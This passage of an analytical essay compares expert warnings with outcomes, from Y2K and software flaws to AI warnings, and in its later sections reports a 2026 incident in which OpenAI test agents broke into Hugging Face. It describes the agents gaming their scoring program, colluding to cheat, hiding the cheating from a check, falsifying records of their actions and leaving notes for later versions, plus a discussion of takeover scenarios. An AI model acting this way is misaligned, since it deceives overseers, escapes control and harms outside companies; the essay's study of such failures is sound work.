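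Italy, Spain and Russia spent much less per person than the United States and had hardly any more trouble. Critics saw this as proof that the Americans had wasted their money. The Senate committee, which admitted it was somewhat surprised, offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use tools and lessons from earlier starters, and they did more in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Multinational companies fixed their own foreign offices. Some organisations set their clocks back, and others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff ready. The United States also had more computers to fix, and they were more closely connected.

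The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Its headline calls companies that did no Y2K work "plain lucky". Luck could explain why one company escaped problems, but not why so many companies in so many countries did.

Some failures went unreported. Deseret News quoted the committee's chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, as saying that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about theirs. The committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them. But the 32 included Britain and Canada, which had prepared thoroughly, so underreporting affected well-prepared countries as well as less prepared ones. Large failures, such as a national power cut, would also have been much harder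 to hide than small ones, such as a billing error.

These objections support the warning more strongly than they support the spending. Every country took some action, so the comparison can't show what would have happened if everyone had ignored the specialists. It does suggest that many organisations could have started later and fixed less. But not everyone could have waited, because the late starters relied on work the early ones had already done.

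Most of the people who declared the Y2K money well spent had supported spending it. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) noted that a House subcommittee reached that conclusion in January 2000 without investigating whether any of the money had been wasted. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reported the argument of its chairman, Stephen Horn, that company boards would never have let publicly traded firms waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But the boards had listened to the same specialists as the government and feared lawsuits, so their spending was hardly independent evidence. In 2009, Slate found that nobody had examined the question properly since.

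Of the four outcomes used to classify the older warnings, the Year 2000 problem was probably a prevented harm for payrolls and bank records, where the flaw was real and common, and a false alarm for most embedded chips. Laypeople who dismissed the whole problem were wrong about the flaw, but closer to right than many specialists about the chance of power cuts.

### An electronic Pearl Harbor

At that House hearing, witnesses said the government now needed an effort on the same scale to protect its computers from attack. Security specialists had been saying so for years. In 1991 the American security writer Winn Schwartau told Congress that an "electronic Pearl Harbor" was waiting to happen, and officials have repeated the phrase ever since. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would destroy property and kill people.

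Some attacks have done physical harm. Stuxnet, a program that specialists discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. But no documented cyberattack has killed nearly as many people as the attack on Pearl Harbor, where about 2,400 Americans died.

Schwartau didn't give a date, so years without such an attack can't prove him wrong, but they can make his prediction less believable. If the chance of an attack were 5% a year, the chance of getting from 1991 to 2026 without one would be only 17%. At 1% a year, it would be 70%. The record therefore counts against specialists who thought the attack was imminent, but hardly at all against those who thought it unlikely but worth preparing for. Better defences or fear of retaliation may also have prevented one.

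Specialists never agreed about this danger. In his 2012 article "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that no cyberattack had yet been an act of war, and that computers were mostly useful for sabotage, spying and subversion.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a good test of warnings about cyberattacks, because many Western commentators expected it to begin with crippling ones. About an hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used, and cut off remote control of 5,800 German wind turbines. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks by early April. That month, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attempt to black out part of the electricity grid. In December 2023, another attack cut off service at Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, which had about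 24 million customers. None of these attacks had a decisive effect on the battlefield, and Russia mostly used missiles when it wanted to destroy power stations.

The specialists were right that Russia would attack Ukraine's networks and had the skill to damage them, but they overestimated how much this would matter in a war. That depends on what armies need and how quickly people can repair things, and a security engineer has little special knowledge of either. Ukraine had also spent years strengthening its defences after the 2015 blackout, with a lot of foreign help, which probably prevented some of the damage the specialists expected.

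### Heartbleed, Spectre, Meltdown and Log4Shell

Warnings about individual software flaws are easier to check than warnings about war. In April 2014, researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might include passwords. Bruce Schneier rated the flaw an eleven on a scale of one to ten.

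Attackers started using Heartbleed within about a day of its disclosure. One of them took the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency, and a security firm linked the flaw to the theft of 4.5 million patients' records from an American hospital company. This harm was serious, but much less than a rating of 11 on a scale of 1 to 10 suggests. The true total may be higher, because attacks through Heartbleed left no trace in ordinary server logs.

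In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in modern processors. These processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the discarded work leaves traces that a malicious program can use to work out other programs' secrets. The flaws affected nearly every computer, and an American response centre at first advised people to replace their processors. More than eight years later, nobody seems to have documented a real attack that used either flaw. Software fixes, some of which slowed computers down, may explain part of this. But an attacker who can already run a program on someone's computer usually has easier ways to steal from it, so there may never have been much harm to prevent.

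Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, was much easier for attackers to use. It was in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to keep records of events. If an attacker could get a program to record a certain line of text, for example by typing it into a chat box, the program would fetch and run the attacker's code. Jen Easterly, the head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, called it one of the most serious flaws she had seen in her career.

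The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry specialists, reviewed the episode in July 2022. It found that attackers had used Log4Shell less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The board also warned that its information was poor because most organisations didn't have to report attacks. One government department had spent 33,000 hours on its response, so the low level of attacks was partly the result of hard work. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. Later that year, American officials revealed that hackers working for Iran had entered a federal agency through a server still vulnerable to Log4Shell.

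In all these cases the specialists correctly described what the flaw allowed and how many computers had it. Their forecasts of what attackers would do with it were much less reliable. Attackers choose among thousands of flaws and have to make money or carry out orders, so an engineer can't tell from the code what they will do.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 14 March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting the flaw, which it had apparently stolen from the US National Security Agency. The body that ran the English health service's computer systems told hospitals in March and April to install the fix, but many didn't.

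On 12 May an attack called WannaCry used the flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts and forced staff to cancel thousands of appointments. A young British researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, and this happened to switch the program off.

NotPetya followed six weeks later. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it soon spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. It used the same flaw in Windows. A fix had been available for three months, and the earlier attack had already shown organisations around the world what would happen if they didn't install it. American officials put the damage at more than $10 billion.

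The warnings about the Windows flaw were true and specific, and the calm of the organisations that ignored them was not evidence that they were safe. Still, the fix would not have stopped all of NotPetya's damage. The program arrived through an update to tax software, which few people had thought to worry about. It also stole passwords from the computers it infected, so one unprotected machine could infect protected ones on the same network.

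Hospitals also had reasons to delay. Installing a fix can stop a scanner from working, and many flaws that Microsoft had earlier called critical never led to anything like WannaCry. The specialists knew that this flaw was dangerous, but to a hospital manager the warning looked like many other urgent messages.

### How often attackers use a known flaw

Security organisations give each publicly disclosed vulnerability a CVE number. They issued more than 40,000 in 2024, according to *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026). Attackers exploit a small share of vulnerabilities, but estimates of that share depend on what researchers count.

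| What was counted | Share exploited |
|---|---|
| All published flaws, ever (Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*) | about 6% |
| All published flaws (Mertens) | about 5–7% |
| Flaws exploited during 2025 (VulnCheck (2026)) | 1% |
| 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly updates (*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025)) | 13 flaws, or 2.2% |

These figures are probably underestimates, because researchers can count only the attacks that someone notices. The US government's list of exploited flaws had 1,513 entries and VulnCheck's had 4,599, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). Fixes also lower the share of flaws that are exploited, because attackers have less reason to use a flaw that most people have fixed.

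Cyentia found that even among exploited flaws, fewer than 5% reached more than a tenth of organisations, so only about three in every thousand published flaws become a danger of that size. But specialists don't raise a general alarm about most flaws. They did for Heartbleed and Log4Shell, and attackers exploited both, so those alarms were better evidence than the base rate suggests.

Security specialists have built the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Cyentia reports that a list of every flaw scoring at least 0.1 would include 80% of the exploited flaws, and that half of the flaws on the list would be exploited. If 6% of all flaws are exploited, a score that high would have a likelihood ratio of roughly 16, which makes it much more informative than a warning about every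 flaw.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reports a less encouraging result, based on the EPSS scores that flaws had received before the US government listed them as exploited. Fewer than 20% had ever scored above 0.5, and 22.4% had no score at all. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the two studies used different thresholds and counted different kinds of exploitation. But a security team that waited for a score above 0.5, meaning an attack was more likely than not, would usually be too late.

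Artificial intelligence is now finding many more flaws, but attacks haven't yet risen to match. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that about 200 flaws joined the company's list of exploited flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 and 196 in the two years before. But the median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's article on the same research, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

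### Why security specialists may lean towards alarm

Security engineers find flaws by looking for the worst thing that could happen to a system, but this is a bad way to estimate ordinary harm. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley calculated the difference for phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. According to Herley, about 0.37% of American users fell victim each year, so a specialist who describes what happens to a victim is describing a loss about 270 times the average user's expected loss.

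Specialists also have more to lose from missing a threat than from raising a false alarm. An engineer who dismisses a flaw that attackers later use to break into her company's systems may lose her job, while few people remember a warning that turned out to be wrong.

Companies that sell security products benefit when customers are afraid, and they produce many of the field's statistics. Estimates of the yearly cost of cybercrime made within about two years of each other ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. AT&T's chief security officer gave the highest estimate in testimony to the US Senate. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains how such estimates can be wrong even when everyone is honest.

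If researchers ask 1,000 people how much money they have lost and scale the answers up to 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 adults. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total. If that person exaggerated or misunderstood the question, other respondents' mistakes can't cancel out the error, because nobody can report a negative loss. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission discarded two implausible answers from a survey of about 5,000 people that would have added $37.3 billion to its estimate of identity theft losses, roughly tripling it.

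Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody should trust the surveys they examined. They worked for Microsoft, whose customers might have blamed it for large losses, but readers can check their arithmetic. Security companies don't always gain from fear. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers use, so it benefits from telling customers that most flaws don't matter.

Herley's other criticism, in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), is that a common kind of security advice is impossible to refute. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure, since someone might break into it tomorrow. To disprove "you are not secure unless you change your password regularly", a critic would have to prove that someone who never changes her password is secure. Herley had used the same short password at a large online shop for fifteen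 years without trouble, but a believer could always reply that he had just been lucky so far.

As a result, specialists keep adding precautions and have no good way to drop any. Together, the rules can become absurd: someone who followed the usual password advice for 100 accounts would have to memorise as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Specialists also disagree widely about which rules matter most, according to a survey of 231 of them that Herley cites.

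Some security warnings are testable despite Herley's argument. A single break-in disproves the claim that a precaution is *enough*, and the claim that it reduces break-ins can be tested by comparing people who take it with people who don't. A specialist who raises an alarm can also make it testable by giving a rate or a date. If short passwords at that shop had a 10% chance of being stolen each year, Herley would have had only a 21% chance of getting through fifteen years unharmed, so his experience would be modest evidence against that figure. Similarly, the warning that AI agents will break into more companies can never be proved wrong unless it includes a number and a deadline, such as "at least three more by next June."

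### What the profession can say in reply

The best argument for thinking about the worst case is that attackers do it too. A bridge engineer can ask how often strong winds occur, because a weak bolt doesn't make them more likely. Attackers look for weaknesses, so a flaw that would cause trouble by chance once in a million uses can cause it every time after someone finds it.

Attackers also get around precautions that seemed complete. The developers of seL4, a small core for operating systems, proved mathematically that information could flow only where the system's rules allowed. Five years later, according to *SoK* (2024), the Spectre attack broke that guarantee by exploiting a flaw in the processor that the software ran on. *Guarantees in Security* (2024), a later version of the same paper, argues that claims of security should improve through counterexamples, much as scientific theories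 do. This is a good answer to people who claim that a system is safe, but it is a weaker answer to Herley's complaint, which was about people who claim that a system is unsafe.

Herley replies that many things that can happen never do. About 94% of published flaws have no known attacks, although a well-known textbook says that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The worst case is a sensible guide for somebody protecting a valuable target from a determined enemy, but it poorly predicts what will happen to everyone else.

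Security researchers also screen each other's warnings. Anyone who claims to have found a flaw usually has to show a proof of concept, a working program that exploits it, and colleagues are rude to people who can't. The Meltdown flaw was alarming partly because its discoverers could show a program reading another program's passwords. Researchers worried less about Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring data, because the demonstrations were slow and unreliable.

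Specialists sometimes make exceptions and act before anyone has demonstrated an attack, when they have other strong evidence. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, treats certain crashes as security flaws before anyone has shown how to exploit them, because attackers have turned thousands of similar crashes into break-ins. Cryptographers held a conference in 2006 on codes that would resist quantum computers, when the largest number such a computer had factored was 15. They relied on a mathematical proof of what a bigger machine could do.

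A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not that anyone will carry it out. A proof of concept is good evidence only if somebody has run it, and published ones may be becoming less reliable. VulnCheck found more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 identifiers, but much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, including programs that didn't work or were misleading.

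The Hugging Face intrusion clearly demonstrated that AI agents can break into a company without instructions to do so. It can't demonstrate that future agents will do something much worse, because nobody can show that in advance without causing the harm. Security engineers who are used to demanding a demonstration may therefore worry too little about a new kind of danger.

### The case for ignoring the experts

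Specialists often complain that ordinary users are too lazy or ignorant to follow security advice. Herley argued in 2009 that users were right to ignore most of it, because the effort of following it would outweigh the harm from the attacks.

He first valued users' time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage. About 180 million American adults used the internet, so an hour from each of them was worth $2.6 billion, and a minute a day from each for a year was worth $15.9 billion.

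Herley then considered the advice to read web addresses carefully to spot phishing sites. Phishing cost Americans about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user. He estimated that each victim also lost ten hours. Since 0.37% of users became victims each year, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year to phishing. Someone who spent a minute a day checking addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much. Even advice that prevented every case would have to take less than 0.4 seconds a day to be worth following.

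Counting the stolen money hardly changes this result, because banks usually repaid victims. Under American rules, a customer who reported an unauthorised transfer within two days could lose at most $50.

Certificate warnings were even less worth users' time. A browser shows one when it can't confirm a website's identity. Herley knew of no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites avoided certificates so as not to trigger a warning, so nearly all the warnings came from honest sites with a badly configured or expired certificate. A warning was less likely on a phishing site than on an honest one (a likelihood ratio below 1), so seeing one should have made a user slightly less suspicious of phishing.

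This is the strongest example of the public's calm being sounder than the specialists' alarm. The users hadn't done the calculations, but they had seen dozens of warnings without coming to harm. Unlike the insurance underwriters, they got quick feedback on a common event.

The argument has limits, some of which Herley stated himself. He thought most of the advice was beneficial if one ignored the effort it took, and he told readers not to take the paper as encouragement to disregard security policies. He measured losses when some people already took precautions and email companies blocked many phishing messages. If everyone stopped being careful, criminals would probably try harder. A minute a day may also be worth less than its share of an hourly wage, since few people could have spent that minute earning money.

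Herley also counted only users' own losses. A hospital that didn't fix its computers in 2017 left its patients without appointments, and its infected machines could attack other organisations. Installing one fix was also a much smaller burden for the hospital than a daily task would be for 180 million people.

Herley's method requires an estimate of how often people become victims. He had one for phishing, and it was low. Nobody has one for a rare and very large harm, such as an electronic Pearl Harbor or an attack by AI agents on a power grid, and ordinary people have had no experience from which to guess it. His calculations can still show that it would be pointless for every citizen to spend a minute a day worrying about AI agents, but not that a company testing those agents should ignore an alert, because its staff can stop the test in minutes and other people would bear much of the harm.

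## Warnings about AI systems from 2019 to 2026

Security companies profit from fear of attackers they didn't create. An AI company that warns about its own model has a more awkward conflict of interest, because the warning also signals to customers and investors that the model is powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic issued three well-known warnings of this kind before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Three earlier warnings

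On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage a user typed in. It held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, and released progressively larger versions instead. In August two young computer scientists from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, which gave anyone who wanted to misuse it more than two months to do so before OpenAI released the original in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. As with the 1976 flu vaccinations, the failure of the precaution showed that the warning was a false alarm, at least for that model. OpenAI had also said it was testing a way to release more capable models later, and its concern about those models looks more justified now that machine-written spam is common.

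John Thickstun, a computer scientist, brought up GPT-2 again in an article about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to AInauten's *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, he argued that when OpenAI says how dangerous AI is, investors hear how powerful it is. The GPT-2 warning does suggest that OpenAI raises alarms readily, but it was a forecast about what strangers would do with a model, while the intrusion had already happened when OpenAI announced its part in it.

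In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Outside security researchers had doubts about the report. Anthropic published none of the technical traces that other defenders would need to check its account against their own networks, and Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, asked why hackers were getting so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up.

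Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have verified its figure of 80 to 90%. The broader claim, that AI agents could carry out most of an intrusion, held up within eight months, when Hugging Face concluded that an agent system had attacked it from end to end. The doubters were right to complain about Anthropic's evidence, but it was wrong to conclude from the missing evidence that such attacks were far off.

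On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. The UK government's AI Security Institute then tested Mythos, which became the first model to finish the Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the Institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company.

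This warning had much better support than the one about GPT-2, because an outside body with no model to sell had confirmed the ability. It is harder to tell whether harm was prevented or the warning was a false alarm. Attackers didn't exploit many more new flaws in the first half of 2026 than before, but Anthropic had restricted the model and companies were fixing what it found. Martin recalls that security professionals mostly responded to Glasswing with respect and gratitude towards the AI companies, though he suspected some of this was contrived.

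### Checking July's claims in August

The Hugging Face intrusion allows a stricter test because many people committed to an interpretation before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on 26 August.

| Claim | Who made it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staged the intrusion for publicity | Mostly laypeople, though some specialists were suspicious | Refuted |
| OpenAI had built a bad test environment | Security specialists and software engineers | Upheld |
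| The agents followed their instructions | Specialists of both kinds, and laypeople | Right about the aim, wrong about the means |
| The intrusion did little harm | A security specialist | Mostly upheld |
| There is therefore little to fear | An economist, by one critic's account | Open |
| Alignment training fails | AI researchers and a journalist | Upheld for these agents, open for others |

The marketing theory was popular among non-experts. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, posted about the intrusion on Bluesky and described the replies in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. One user called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* pointed out that the users who annoyed Newton were all pseudonymous and none was an expert.

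Some better-informed people were suspicious too. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated a software engineer's remark that OpenAI's statement read like marketing. On 23 July, *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in his title whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt".

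The evidence rules out a staged event. Hugging Face had found the intruders and called in law enforcement before OpenAI knew that they were its own agents, and three outside investigators later read the agents' messages. A hoax would have required Hugging Face to lie to the police for another company's benefit. Pixel Envy's writer, who is not an AI enthusiast, thought that good sceptics follow the evidence and that Hugging Face had provided plenty. The evidence does not rule out the weaker suspicion that OpenAI described a real failure in a way that flattered its models.

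### A bad test environment

The people who blamed the test environment were right. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar noted that the agents could falsify the record of their own actions, and that basic security engineering keeps audit records out of reach of the system being audited. He also thought ordinary monitoring of network traffic should have caught the agents. Haldar was explaining the failure after the August reports rather than predicting it, but Martin and others had criticised the lack of supervision before then.

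The test also gave the agents a reason to misbehave. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that 30–40% of the ExploitGym tasks were, by its authors' estimate, impossible to solve, which nobody had intended. Training had made the agents very persistent even when a task looked impossible, and OpenAI stopped watching them after giving them the tasks.

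Other testers were slow to learn from this. A week after OpenAI's admission, the AI Security Institute ran the test in which an agent broke into GitHub. Martin suspects that the institute mainly regrets not changing its methods at once.

Haldar concluded that the intrusion was more a systems problem than an alignment problem. The August reports support calling it a systems problem more strongly than they support putting alignment second. A well-built sandbox would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but they would still have been trying to deceive the scoring program inside it. Starting with the sandbox is reasonable if the only goal is to prevent a repetition, but anticipating what later models will do requires asking why the agents attempted the deception.

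### Agents that followed their instructions

Soon after OpenAI's admission, Martin spoke on a panel held by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to the institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, he said that the model had not gone rogue, and that it had done what it was told but should not have been able to. Marcus, too, saw the system as "following instructions, but not setting high level goals", and found some comfort in that. One of Newton's critics on Bluesky went further, saying that the only intent came from the prompt.

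They were right that the agents never dropped the aim OpenAI had given them, to pass the test. But OpenAI had asked them to solve each task by exploiting a particular flaw. According to Cotra, within an hour of the message board's creation one agent had proposed a way to cheat on every task, and within four hours another had confirmed that it worked. The agents spent the next five days trying to hide the cheating from a check that OpenAI hadn't switched on. Dozens or hundreds of agents worked on each of these projects.

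Some agents also took risks with their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One had plenty of its budget left and hesitated, but went ahead when other agents pressed it. Another, which had thought up this kind of experiment, agreed to run a riskier version and then backed out. Marcus's description in July, "just trying to cheat on a test", understates what happened, because nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to help one another cheat.

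Many commentators also made the same mistake about the motive. Newton, Marcus, the SANS Institute and Scott Alexander all wrote that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers, and Cotra has said she thought so too before she saw the transcripts. Most of the agents already had the answers. The journalist, cognitive scientist, security professionals and AI researcher in this group had all relied on the same early accounts, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

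By July, Reuters had reported, citing three unnamed people, that an agent had left notes on OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself. Newton was alarmed by this and got a hostile reception on Bluesky. Pixel Envy suggested that the notes corresponded to a piece of code in Hugging Face's account of the attack, although Reuters' sources had placed them at OpenAI. The August reports described tens of thousands of messages between agents, so Newton, who had no technical credentials, had been right to worry about the notes.

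### Little harm and little to fear

Martin's judgement that the real-world harm was negligible has mostly proved correct. No patient missed an operation, and no customer is known to have lost money. There was some harm, though, because Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core computer clusters, a detail from the company's technical report that came up in Cotra's interview.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the economist Tyler Cowen went further and took the mild outcome as a reason to worry less about AI. Alexander, who writes that blog, compared this to a patient who learns that he has cancer, notices that his first symptom is only a slight cough, and decides that cancer can't be so bad. The comparison assumes that the danger grows, which is part of what Cowen and Alexander disagree about, but it does show why the mildness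 of a first incident is weak evidence. Suppose the first known incident would be mild 80% of the time if the danger is serious and 95% of the time if it isn't. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance of serious danger should then lower that estimate only to about 46% after a mild incident. The same reader has also just learned that agents will attack a company without being told to, which should probably raise the estimate by more than the mild outcome lowers it.

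The agents were also easy to notice. Rob T. Lee, the SANS Institute's chief of research, told the panel that the model was loud and repetitive because nobody had instructed it to be stealthy, and he advised companies to practice for an attacker who uses such a model quietly. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, said that the later stage, in which an adversary deliberately directs a model of this kind, hadn't happened yet. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report of Chinese espionage, unless he meant only the newest models.

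### Failed alignment training

Newton thought the intrusion showed that alignment work wasn't keeping up with the development of models. This is hard to dispute in the case of the agents tested, and OpenAI itself later blamed misaligned strategies.

It is still unknown whether alignment training fails in general. Marcus said in July that OpenAI had deliberately set up the test to show how bad things could be, and that the normal guardrails might have prevented the attack, though he expected them to be permeable. The outside investigators couldn't examine the training that preceded the test, so they couldn't say which part of it had produced the behaviour. The switched-off monitoring that OpenAI reported in October suggests that the unusual test wasn't the whole cause, but that is evidence about one company's models.

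In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that presenting selected passages of AI output as signs of malicious intent bordered on "research malpractice." He cited research showing that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer, and that models sound more like rogue machines from science fiction when a prompt mentions that they are AI.

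This is a good reason to distrust a frightening sentence when there is no other evidence. The reason is less persuasive when an agent writes that it will risk its own task to help the other agents and then does so, because the action can be checked separately. One of Newport's readers replied that describing agents as having goals also helps people make predictions. For example, the agents wouldn't have done much of what they did if they hadn't expected the scoring program to check how they got their answers.

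### Where the specialists parted ways

At the SANS Institute's panel, Joshua Wright, who tests companies' defences for a living, found nothing new in the attack's techniques. He thought the agents had mixed clever moves with baffling ones and fell well short of the best human attackers. Willison, in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the same attack "*very* sophisticated". They were probably using different standards, and both views are consistent with the same account of what the agents had done.

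Newton reported that some AI safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems without human help. One break-in doesn't show that a model can do this, and Alderson had pointed out that Hugging Face is an unusually rich target because it runs so much untrusted code for other people. But OpenAI applied the label for the first time soon afterwards, on 1 September, to a different model.

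Some people find the intrusion less frightening because they know how break-ins usually go. Pixel Envy noted that the attack used common techniques and required nothing like general intelligence. Wright drew the less comforting conclusion that these techniques keep succeeding because many organisations haven't done the routine work of stopping them, so an attacker can get a long way just by being persistent. Mogull thought that large numbers of agents working together were new, and that companies would face attacks everywhere at once.

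Security professionals weren't all calm either, despite their familiarity with security. On 23 July, Hamiel (2026) urged perspective in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident* because "everyone in cybersecurity" was losing their minds. Around the end of the month, Martin noticed the mood turn against the AI companies. Veterans of the field remarked that if they had tested their own tools this way, they would be facing lawsuits or awaiting trial.

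Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the intrusion to the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that spread out of control to thousands of computers. A court convicted the student under that law, even though he said he had meant no harm. The comparison may not hold in court, because the student put his program on the internet on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents off the internet. Schneier's complaint was about accountability, and a reader could share it without expecting AI to become more dangerous.

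| Specialist | Field | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Security testing | Companies haven't fixed ordinary weaknesses |
| Mogull | Cloud security | Large numbers of agents attacking at once |
| Martin | Security policy | Testers don't watch or control their agents |
| Schneier | Security | Nobody is holding OpenAI to account |
| Marcus | Cognitive science and AI | More incidents, with no guarantee against worse ones |
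| Newport | Computer science | Companies run unpredictable agents unsupervised |
| Cotra | Risks from AI | Agents could secretly gain a foothold in an AI company |

Asking these seven people only whether they were worried would miss most of what they think. Martin told the SANS Institute's panel to expect stormy times but no apocalypse, and he wants owners to be legally responsible for their agents. Newport mocks talk of AI civilizations, but he wants companies to stop running such experiments. Marcus found the suspicion about marketing plausible but still called for the industry to slow down or pause. They disagree with Cotra mainly about what future agents might do, which the August reports couldn't settle.

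### Facts and words

Much of the argument after the August reports was about wording. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster, wrote a popular account of the intrusion in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Haldar preferred the dry style of an air-crash report and objected to phrases such as "giddy with excitement". Newport thought such language encouraged people to imagine a single being with bad intentions.

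Patel and Newport both accept that hundreds of agents left one another messages and worked together without permission, and Newport found this the most unexpected and interesting part of the story. If they disagree only about whether to call it a civilization, and not about what happened, nothing in OpenAI's logs can prove either of them wrong. The word still matters because laypeople may infer from it that the agents had lasting institutions or wanted independence.

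Martin had similar trouble with "rogue" and "autonomous". In his August essay he wrote that neither word quite fits an agent that pursues a task people gave it in a way they didn't want, and admitted that he had no better one. Newton thinks people who dismiss AI are obsessed with definitions because arguing about terms lets them avoid the underlying issue. That is true of some of his critics, but a claim that agents follow their instructions can also be a factual claim that looks like an argument about terms, as it was here.

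Newport gave a factual explanation of the word "swarm". He first described it as a mundane way of managing long prompts, used by many coding tools, in which one program breaks a job into pieces and hands each piece to a helper. His readers objected that the agents at OpenAI had been separate from the start, with no program in charge. On 1 September, after reading the investigators' report, he added a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently run many hundreds of independent agents. The model behind them was reportedly tuned towards cooperation, which he thought might make their communication somewhat expected.

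Newport knew how such systems normally work and had assumed that this one worked the same way. A layperson couldn't have made that mistake or spotted it. He also corrected it publicly within days, showing the responsiveness to criticism that Elizabeth Anderson told laypeople to look for.

### A scenario based on real events

In August, before the reports came out, Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, about how quickly AI systems might improve themselves. In his introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, he wrote that he had long been sceptical of a sudden leap to machines far beyond human ability. The two also argued at length about whether the kind of cheating behind the Hugging Face intrusion could grow into an attempt by AI systems to take over the world.

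Greenblatt described a concrete scenario of how things could go wrong. He was one of the three outside investigators and had based some of the details on what OpenAI's agents had done, but he couldn't say so yet. After the reports appeared, Patel acknowledged that he had dismissed things as far-fetched that had already happened. He later told Cotra in an interview that he found the worry about a takeover more compelling than he had a couple of months earlier.

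Greenblatt's alarm was stronger evidence than Patel could have known. Greenblatt had worried about such things for years, so he sounded like a habitual worrier even when he had learned something new. The best a listener can do is ask a specialist whether she knows relevant facts she isn't free to discuss, and give some weight to a careful yes. But anyone can claim to have secrets, and most secrets don't become public within weeks, as Greenblatt's did.

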